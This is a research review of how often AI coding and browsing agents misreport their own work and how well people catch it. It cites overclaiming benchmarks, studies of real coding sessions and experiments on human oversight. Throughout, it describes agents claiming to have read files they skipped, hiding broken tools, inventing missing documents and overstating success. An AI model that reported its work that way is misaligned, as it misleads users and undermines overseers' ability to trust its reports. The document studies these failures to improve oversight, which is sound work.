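# Human detection of AI misreports about its own work as reliance on AI grows

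## What is an AI misreport, and what does it take to notice one?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools, such as opening and editing files, running commands and reading the output. When it finishes, it writes the user a work report, a message describing what it did and what resulted. The software around the agent keeps an action log, a record of every tool call and its result, which the agent does not write. A misreport is a work report that states, or by omission implies, something about the work that the action log contradicts or does not support. For example, suppose someone asks an agent to review the 40 files of a small program before release. The agent opens 25 of them, finds two bugs, and reports that it has reviewed all 40. This is a misreport because only 25 files appear in the action log.

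The user in this story will probably read the report and not the log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes how software developers now hand off a task and come back to a report instead of following each step. An agent that resumes the work in a later session depends on the same kind of record. A false statement can therefore pass from one reader to the next without anyone checking it against what the agent did. To find out whether people get worse at catching such statements as they rely more on AI, we need to distinguish a few things that are often grouped together as "trusting AI."

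The 40-file case is invented, but real cases look much like it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents five file-review tasks and compared their reports with their logs. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. It opened 175 of 221 files but told the user that it had read all 221, "not a sample". One of the 46 unopened files contained a fault the researchers had planted, and the review missed it. The claim to have read all 221 files is an overclaim, a misreport that explicitly asserts work the agent did not do.

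Omissions are harder to identify. On the same task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra opened 136 files and correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But an agent can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra didn't say that it had left 85 files unopened. An agent can also claim more than its evidence supports. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that the checker had run on 236 files, then announced "All clean." That line didn't show whether the checker had found any problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

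### Misreports, defects, hallucinations and lies

A defect is a fault in the delivered work. If the agent in the opening example had written "I read 25 of the 40 files", its review would still have been incomplete, but its report would have been accurate. Smyth and colleagues describe a real case in which Claude Fable 5, reviewing a company's cloud set-up, honestly disclosed which parts it had read in full and which it had only swept. The review was still faulty, because the agent opened the file containing a disabled fraud alarm and failed to flag it. An agent can also misreport work it did correctly. One studied by Yang and colleagues correctly created four to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the true total was 10.

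Most experiments on people overseeing AI have asked them to find defects in its work. Someone who is good at spotting bugs in code may never think to check whether the agent ran the tests it listed, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about how well people notice misreports.

Misreports are about the agent's own work, unlike factual hallucinations, which are errors about the world. If an agent wrongly writes that a programming library dropped a certain function last year, a reader can check that against the documentation. To check a misreport, the reader needs the log. Smyth and colleagues point out that the records that refute an overclaim are already in the agent's context when it writes the report. The two kinds of error can overlap. Yang and colleagues count wrong technical explanations, such as a false rule about what a tool prints, as "unfaithful" claims if the agent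 offered them as findings from the task.

A misreport also doesn't have to be a lie. A lie requires an intention to deceive, and we could establish that only by knowing what the agent represented to itself when it wrote the sentence. The agent may have lost track of which files it had opened, or it may have learned in training that complete-sounding reports earn approval. Either way, the person about to release the program has a false report, and they can confirm this from the log without knowing the agent's motives.

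Records of the work usually settle whether a disputed claim is true, but not always. Of 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected, 56 stayed unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. Checking a claim to have read a file also requires a rule for what counts as reading it. Smyth and colleagues credited an agent with a whole file if one distinctive line of it reached the agent's context. By that rule, GPT-5.6-sol passed when it reported reading all 240 files of a set of mathematical proofs, although only 57% of the lines had reached its context. A reader with a stricter standard might object to that report.

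### Reliance, trust and oversight

Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person uses and acts on AI output in place of their own work. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the AI will do the work well and report it truthfully. This distinction goes back to a review of research on how people use automatic equipment. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, a programmer might doubt an agent but still use its work to meet a deadline.

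Oversight is checking the AI's work and reports, and stepping in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines it in terms of monitoring and intervening. Trust is a doubtful predictor of oversight, though it is easy to survey. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they generally trust the chatbot's answers and whether they double-check before acting on them. The correlation was .01, with a 95% interval from −.15 to .17. A weak link could still exist, because the survey used only one question for each attitude or habit and people may overstate how much they check. The survey also didn't measure actual checking or the detection of false reports. Even so, researchers need to measure oversight directly rather than infer a fall in it from a rise in trust.

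Relying more on AI is not in itself a mistake. Lee and See also count rejecting capable automation as a failure, and cite paper-mill operators who undermined the benefit of automated controllers by refusing to use them. Checking also takes time. Suppose a proper check of a work report takes 20 minutes and always finds any misreport, while an unnoticed misreport takes two hours to fix. If one report in a hundred is false, each 20-minute check saves an average of just over one minute of repair. If one in three is false, it saves an average of 40 minutes. Current coding agents seem closer to the second case, since Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled, though some errors, such as a miscounted to-do list, would take less than two hours to fix.

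A person who checks less because the agent has become more dependable may be acting sensibly. The detection rate, the share of misreports that the person notices, can fall while the damage also falls. If an agent misreports 30 times in 100 and its user catches 80% of the misreports, six go unnoticed. If a better agent misreports four times in 100 and its user catches half, two go unnoticed. Checking less becomes a problem when people cut back further than the agent's actual record warrants, and a person who has stopped checking has little way to learn that record.

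### What noticing requires

To notice a misreport, a person has to check, the check has to be able to reveal the problem, and the person has to recognise what it reveals. Reliance on AI could weaken any of these.

In the 40-file case, the most likely failure is that nobody checks. The report reads well and lists two real bugs, so the user moves on. The user's skill is irrelevant because they never use it. Research on older automation describes a related lapse called automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine that has so far been reliable.

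Suppose the user does check, and confirms that both reported bugs are real. This cannot expose the misreport, because both bugs are in files the agent opened. Asking the agent whether it is sure may only produce a second report. Counting the opened files in the action log would expose the misreport. A check can seem rigorous and still be useless for catching a misreport. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared code repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) that it was supposed to update had not changed. Rerunning the 225 tests would not have revealed the error, because they would have passed again. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

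A user can fail at the last step even with the evidence on the screen. A log may run to hundreds of entries, and the important fact is often something missing from it, such as the 15 files that never appear. A user skimming the log of GPT-5.6-terra's payments review would find a compile command that ran over all 221 modules and could easily take it as proof that the agent had read them. To recognise the gap, the user needs some knowledge of what compiling does.

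*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this division. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants who missed the fault had made only generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would show it, or misread evidence that did. The study measured the detection of defects, and nobody has shown that misreports go unnoticed in the same proportions. The paper also separates perceived oversight (how carefully people feel they have checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly do to check) and effective oversight (whether they find and fix the fault). Someone can feel careful and visibly check the code but still hand it over broken.

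### Telling reports apart and being ready to object

A detection rate is ambiguous on its own, because a user who objects to every report catches every misreport but is useless as an overseer. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, where they design tests of how well job candidates work with AI. Because a score that counts only the errors caught rewards candidates for objecting to everything, their scoring also has to count wrongful objections.

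The standard tool is signal detection theory, which psychologists use wherever people have to tell two kinds of thing apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and it fits work reports equally well. The experimenter needs to know which reports are false, and the surest way is to use planted misreports, false reports inserted on purpose. An objection to a false report is a hit. An objection to a true one is a false alarm. From the two rates come two measures:

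d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z of 50% is 0, z of 80% is 0.84, z of 20% is −0.84 and z of 5% is −1.64. The formulas assume that every report gives its reader some amount of evidence that something is off, and that this amount follows one bell curve for true reports and another, of the same width, for false ones. False reports give more evidence on average, but the curves overlap, and the reader objects whenever the evidence passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the curves and measures how well the person tells false reports from true ones. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves and measures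 how much suspicion the person needs before objecting. Positive values of c mean reluctance to object. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to calculate both measures from experimental data, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to language models that must decide when to act.

Suppose a person at first catches 80% of misreports and wrongly objects to 20% of true reports. After some months of heavy AI use, they catch only 50% of misreports, but they also wrongly object to only 5% of true reports. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell misreports from true reports, has barely changed, from 1.68 to 1.64. Their criterion has risen from 0 to 0.82, which means they have become less willing to object. The lower catch rate alone would wrongly suggest a serious loss of skill.

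If false alarms had stayed at 20%, the same fall in hits would have halved d', which would be a real loss of discrimination. The table compares these cases and adds one that is easy to misread, in which a person judges as well as ever but now checks only half the reports and accepts the rest unread.

| Case | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
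| Less ready to object | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Less able to tell | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Checks only half the reports | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |

Among 1,000 reports of which 100 are false, a user whose criterion shifts from the first row to the second misses 30 more misreports but makes 135 fewer needless objections. Whether that shift is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed misreport does.

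In the last row, d' has fallen well below its starting value even though the person's ability hasn't changed, because d' is computed over all reports, including those the person accepted without checking. An experimenter who wants to know whether reliance has weakened people's judgement or only made them check less must therefore record which reports they checked. Small samples are also a problem, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, and a participant who sees ten planted misreports may well catch all or none of them. The usual fix is to add half a case to each cell of the tally before calculating the rates, although this makes d' slightly too low.

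## How often do AI agents misreport what they did?

Published rates of misreporting range from about 4% to more than 80%, mainly because researchers gave agents different tasks and counted different things. The studies in this section measured how often agents write false or misleading reports, not how often people notice them.

### Reviews of many files

The 221-file payments review described earlier comes from OverclaimBench, a test suite that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026. The other four tasks ask an agent to audit a billing service (100 files), review a company's cloud set-up (100 files), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files) and turn a software team's backlog into a plan (519 documents). For each task, the agent had to write a one-page brief and say how it had scoped its review. The researchers broke no tools and put no pressure on the agents to hide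 anything. Each set of files would have fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of any of the eight commercial models, filling at most 76% of it. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

As described earlier, a file counted as "touched" if at least one distinctive line from it reached the agent's context. Lines read by a subagent, a helper that the agent had started, also counted.

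Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each of those 774 reports with the list of untouched files. By its verdicts, the agent explicitly claimed a full review in 409 reports, didn't mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. The first two groups were misleading, and they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs. The model judged each report eight times and was unanimous on 91% of them, so its verdicts were consistent, though they could still be wrong.

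Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all "in full". False claims of a complete review were about equally common whether an agent had read less than a tenth of the material or almost all of it, so a reader couldn't tell from the claim how much the agent had skipped.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. This is probably because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the rest. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But their users knew that the review was incomplete.

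### Do stronger models misreport less?

The table gives each model's results as percentages of its runs, except for the last column, which covers only the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Touched every file | Overclaimed | Kept quiet about gap | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 48 | 14 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 75 |
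| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 44 | 31 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 28 | 46 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 95 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 31 | 8 | 65 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 35 | 5 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 42 | 15 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 42 | 5 | 82 |

Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the test, misled its user in 40 out of 100 runs, compared with 62 for Sonnet 5. It also completed the review nearly twice as often. Among incomplete reviews, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reporting in either the Claude or the GPT family. Stronger models produced fewer false reports because they completed more reviews.

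A second experiment with six of the models supports this. In 600 runs the researchers told agents to hand substantial parts of the work to subagents, and in another 600 they forbade it. Using subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and reduced misleading reports from 46% of all runs to about 31%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. People who move to a more capable set-up should therefore see fewer misreports, but they can't expect the agents to be more likely to disclose incomplete work.

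Differences between companies' models are harder to interpret. Each commercial model ran in its own maker's software, which may affect how it reads and reports. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. They chose large, interconnected collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. They caution against applying their rates to agent work in general.

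### Reports from ordinary coding work

AI agents also misreport their work outside the laboratory. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files, and it reported finishing all 80 after opening only 11. We can't infer from a second-hand anecdote how common this is.

The best evidence on how often AI agents misreport their work is a November 2026 study by Yang and colleagues. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one work report from each session where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the records of the work, and another verified the labels. They found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did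 not support in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim and 100 contained several. They describe this as a finding about their sample, not an estimate for the whole collection. The developers had all volunteered to log their sessions in public repositories, and some claims could not be settled either way.

The same researchers also examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Overstated task success was by far the largest category, at 69.3%. One agent, asked to add a dropdown for domains, updated one form and said "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

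Another 13.3% misreported observations, such as a count, an action or the result of a check. One agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only supporting code. Faulty technical explanations made up 12.4%. In one of these, an agent blamed an audio component for a program's silence without isolating it as the cause. The remaining category, misattributed evidence, accounted for 8.3%. In one case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production based on a health check of an older version. The shares total slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories.

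Users had noticed all of these claims, so the mix may not represent misreports in general. Users often discover overstated success when they try the feature and it doesn't work. A false claim to have reviewed a file may cause no visible trouble for months.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the time users spent reading, thinking or typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. The effects of misreports that nobody challenged are unknown.

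### Why thin is not the same as false

A report can also leave out most of the work without misleading anyone. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used all 5,851 sessions in the same SWE-chat collection, with 355,942 tool calls. In the 5,115 sessions where they could compare a report with a log, the average report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions.

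Scores are low largely because reports are much shorter than the sessions they describe. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session can't score above 7%, however honest it is. If an agent writes "I fixed the date bug, but two tests still fail," few users would also want a list of the searches and file reads that led to the fix. An omission becomes a misreport when it implies something untrue, as when an agent writes "I reviewed the program" after opening 25 of its 40 files. The 9.4% figure doesn't separate misleading omissions from harmless ones.

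Reports that leave out many of the agent's actions make its work harder to check. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, its answers scored an average of 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log. A person who wants to check the process therefore has to open the log. Omissions are also a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

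The study also compared agents' reports with the plans they had stated beforehand. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of .55). If this pattern is real, it matters because a user who remembers the plan might find such a report especially convincing. But part of the correlation is built into the measure. A report can be closer to the plan than to the log only if the agent departed from the plan. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log.

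### Obstacles and accidents

Some experiments deliberately give the agent something to hide. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, built 200 tasks that an agent could not properly complete, because a tool was broken, say, or a requested document did not exist. Their definition of "upward deception" is

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R is the final report, τ is the full record of what the agent did, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In other words, the task looks successful from the report but not from the record. Despite its name, this definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

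In a test of 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, the models failed to disclose that their file-reading tool was broken in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the user asked for a document that did not exist, the models invented one and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases, without any hint that it was synthetic.

The instructions caused part of the problem. Many tasks asked for only a multiple-choice answer or a fixed data format, which left little room to mention a broken tool. For the three models examined more closely, dropping the format requirement cut the rate of undisclosed failures from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but the rates still ranged from 25% to 50%.

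*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The researchers gave agents running on small open-weight models access to test databases, with requests such as freeing disk space or tidying up. In the main set of trials, 739 runs did some damage, and 616 of those produced a report. An automatic check flagged 49 reports (8.0%) for missing or denying the change. The researchers reread these and found that 23 were accurate, leaving 26 (4.2%).

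This is a minimum, because a report could pass the check and still mislead. The check looked for the name of a changed object and for denials that anything had changed, and nobody reread the reports that passed. Agents may also have had less reason to hide damage, because they often deleted data by taking their instructions literally, and "I removed the backup table" would then describe a success. In another 123 damaging runs, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had used up its allotted turns. A missing report is also a failure, but a user can hardly overlook it.

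### Why the rates differ so much

How often agents misreport depends on the task, because an agent can hide a failure only if there is one. Guo and colleagues obstructed every task, so every run gave the agent an opportunity to hide a failure. In ordinary coding sessions, much of the work goes well, and an accurate report of that work also makes the agent look good.

The reported rate depends just as much on how misreporting is defined. The OverclaimBench runs alone could yield a rate of 36% (explicit overclaims among all runs), 55% (adding silent omissions) or 80% (counting only incomplete reviews). The ranking of models also depends on this choice. Grok-4.6 has the lowest rate of explicit overclaims, at 8%, but it left so many gaps undisclosed that it misled users more often than Opus 5. Some figures use a different denominator. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions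 in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment, which does not directly measure the share of reports that are false.

The measured rate of misreporting also depends on who checks the claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check agents' claims against the logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had judged 33 of those claims unsupported, while the human coder judged 63 unsupported. One was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through the test files but never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly draw no conclusions from the model's overall rate of 35.3% unsupported claims. That rate is close to the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, but their figure is a share of reports, not of individual claims.

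The 37% is probably the most relevant of these numbers for someone who uses coding agents at work, since it comes from ordinary tasks and human labels. However, a miscounted list and a fix that never reached production count as equally unfaithful in this figure.

### What developers find in their own models

AI companies now look for misreports too. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards, or documents, that accompany Anthropic's Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours seen in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 may pass on its subagents' claims to the user without verifying them.

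OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, as better aligned than that model, particularly at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. An agent can do both and still misdescribe its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It tells readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of OpenAI's monitoring and the findings on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested.

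### Why agents misreport

The leading explanation is that training rewards apparent success. If a grader sees a confident report but not the action log, a model gets the same reward for claiming to have read 240 proofs as for reading them, with far less work. Smyth and colleagues add another possible explanation, that the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing a task from saying it was finished, and the difference would appear only on longer, more tedious work. Showing graders the log might address the first problem, and including harder tasks in training might address the second. The researchers did not test either explanation.

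The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which traced false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. This seems to have helped only in some cases. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always disclosed that a requested document did not exist, but failed to disclose a broken file reader 62.5% of the time. The later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have completed.

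Agents may also treat a failed tool call as a minor glitch because it reaches them as ordinary text. In later work on the same tasks, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failures. Undisclosed failures with the broken file reader fell from 92.5% to 25%. But when the agent could read only a decoy file with a similar name, it still presented the decoy's contents as those of the real file in 45% of cases, down from 52.5%. A clear way to report failure seems to help most when the agent has no substitute available.

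Cost pressure could explain why the work is incomplete. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to favour long answers, developers then pushed models to be concise to save money, and models pushed too far do less than the user asked. This would explain the unread files but not the claim to have read them.

Some false claims may instead come from misreading. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, in some runs the model restated the step in its correct form and certified the proof, claiming to have checked it line by line. It may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the written steps. OverclaimBench would count that file as touched, so its misleading rate excludes such errors.

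If rewards for apparent success are the main cause of misreports, they also affect how hard misreports are to catch. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to evaluators but not correspondingly more accurate. Nobody has shown this effect in models' reports on their own work. If it occurs there, training removes the false reports that graders notice, and users receive the ones most likely to get past a human reader.

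## How well do people catch misreports and hidden faults today?

In the closest available experiments, people often missed around half of the errors the researchers knew about, and they usually felt confident in their judgement. These experiments tested whether people notice faults in code, wrong answers from a web-browsing agent, and false statements about a program or an article. None of them measured how often people catch an AI's false reports about its own work.

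### Following 71 hidden faults

Dissanayake and colleagues give the most detailed account of where checking fails. Each of their 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a silent fault in the other two. Participants had to get the tests to pass before handing over the code, and were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. The study recorded outcomes for 71 of the 72 tasks with a silent fault.

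In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the faulty version ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge could reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero.

The table follows the 71 tasks through the steps that led most participants to a fix.

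| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent fault | 71 |
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, so they resolved 28 of the 71, or 39%.

Of the 43 unresolved tasks, 34 ended before the participant had produced any evidence of the fault. In six of these, participants ran only the required tests. In 23 they made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code, and in five they tested for a problem that the code didn't have. When participants did produce such evidence, they recognised the fault in 30 of 35 cases, so their main difficulty was working out what to test. Someone checking a work report has an advantage because the action log already contains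 much of the evidence, but they still have to think to look for it.

The 39% figure depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund fault, but only one of 12 resolved a fault that merged back-to-back classes into one time slot.

One participant said of the tests they ran, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Developers also rely on tests this way outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes some who treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct.

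### Confidence after a miss

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they answered 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the fault and 4.12 when they hadn't. Users who checked further only when they felt unsure would therefore miss most of these faults.

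Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved faults and 3.49 for unresolved ones. Sixteen people resolved one silent fault and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and finding a fault may make people feel they were thorough.

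Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they found the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the fault, so we can't conclude that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the fault in the other tasks.

### Practice, experience and recent failures

The participants improved quickly, resolving 27.8% of silent faults in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second. They checked beyond the required tests in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but their checks were better in the second, when they recognised the fault in 54.3% of tasks, up from 30.6%.

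Between the rounds, however, the researchers had shown participants how their first three solutions did. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. People who use agents at work rarely get such feedback. The improvement suggests that people can learn to check better when they find out what they missed, but practice with the tasks may also have helped.

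People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably more thorough or successful than those who rarely did. This is some evidence against the idea that users learn to oversee agents simply by using them. There was also no sign that frequent users did worse, but with 36 people, a correlation weaker than about .33 would not have reached statistical significance. Python skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

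A recent failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If the effect is real, a single success can be enough to make people accept work routinely again. But the 9% comes from only six people, and different tasks appeared at different points in the sequence. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they still call it suggestive. Overall, participants resolved roughly four in ten silent faults whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the round. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it didn't measure how checking changes over months of use.

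### When the agent's own account is wrong

People overseeing an agent often see its account of the work as well as the result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each step, screenshots and a final summary. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

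In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One participant wanted a pizza and two side dishes. The participant read on screen that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. This is only one case, but it involved a real user missing a real misreport.

Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

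In the second study, people judged finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the questions may explain some of the difference.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page or skip a step. A work report that lists sensible steps could reassure readers in the same way.

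For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this new interface and four with a version of the original, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the older one, a difference too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. The paper's figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two when they used the older one.

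The new interface helped participants find errors faster. When they correctly rejected an answer, they took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the old interface. But it also seems to have made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the old.

False reports may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a conspicuous green check mark beside it. They suggest that these marks may have raised confidence. Participants therefore probably saw some false claims of completion, but the researchers did not measure how often participants caught them.

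### Poor judgement or reluctance to object

Two further experiments help to show whether people miss false statements because they can't recognise them or because they are reluctant to object.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, which is a line of code stating what should be true of the function's result. The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about the same in both cases, around 4 out of 5.

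Some assertions came with a plain-English comment. These comments did not help overall, and vague ones seem to have done harm. Programmers were right 54.3% of the time when the comment left out part of what the assertion required, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment, though this comparison is only descriptive. They were also more confident with the vague comments. Work reports usually leave out most of what the agent did, so they may also make readers feel that they understand the work better while omitting the detail they need.

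Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check AI-extracted answers about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were deliberately false. One group could consult the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, but it sometimes explained why a false answer was wrong. They had told the third group that a different AI would check the answer.

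Participants given the explanations took 25 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 46 seconds for those given the full article. But they accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only about 70% were true, and they were worse at detecting the false ones. Their confidence did not differ from that of the other groups.

The table gives sensitivity (d') and response criterion (c), calculated from each experiment's average results. These values are approximate because they come from group averages, not from individual participants. For Irons and colleagues, the rejection rates follow from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were false.

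| Experiment and material shown | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali, all conditions | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Irons and colleagues, full article | 74% | 9% | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Irons and colleagues, three passages | 81% | 16% | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| Irons and colleagues, AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.83 | 1.15 |

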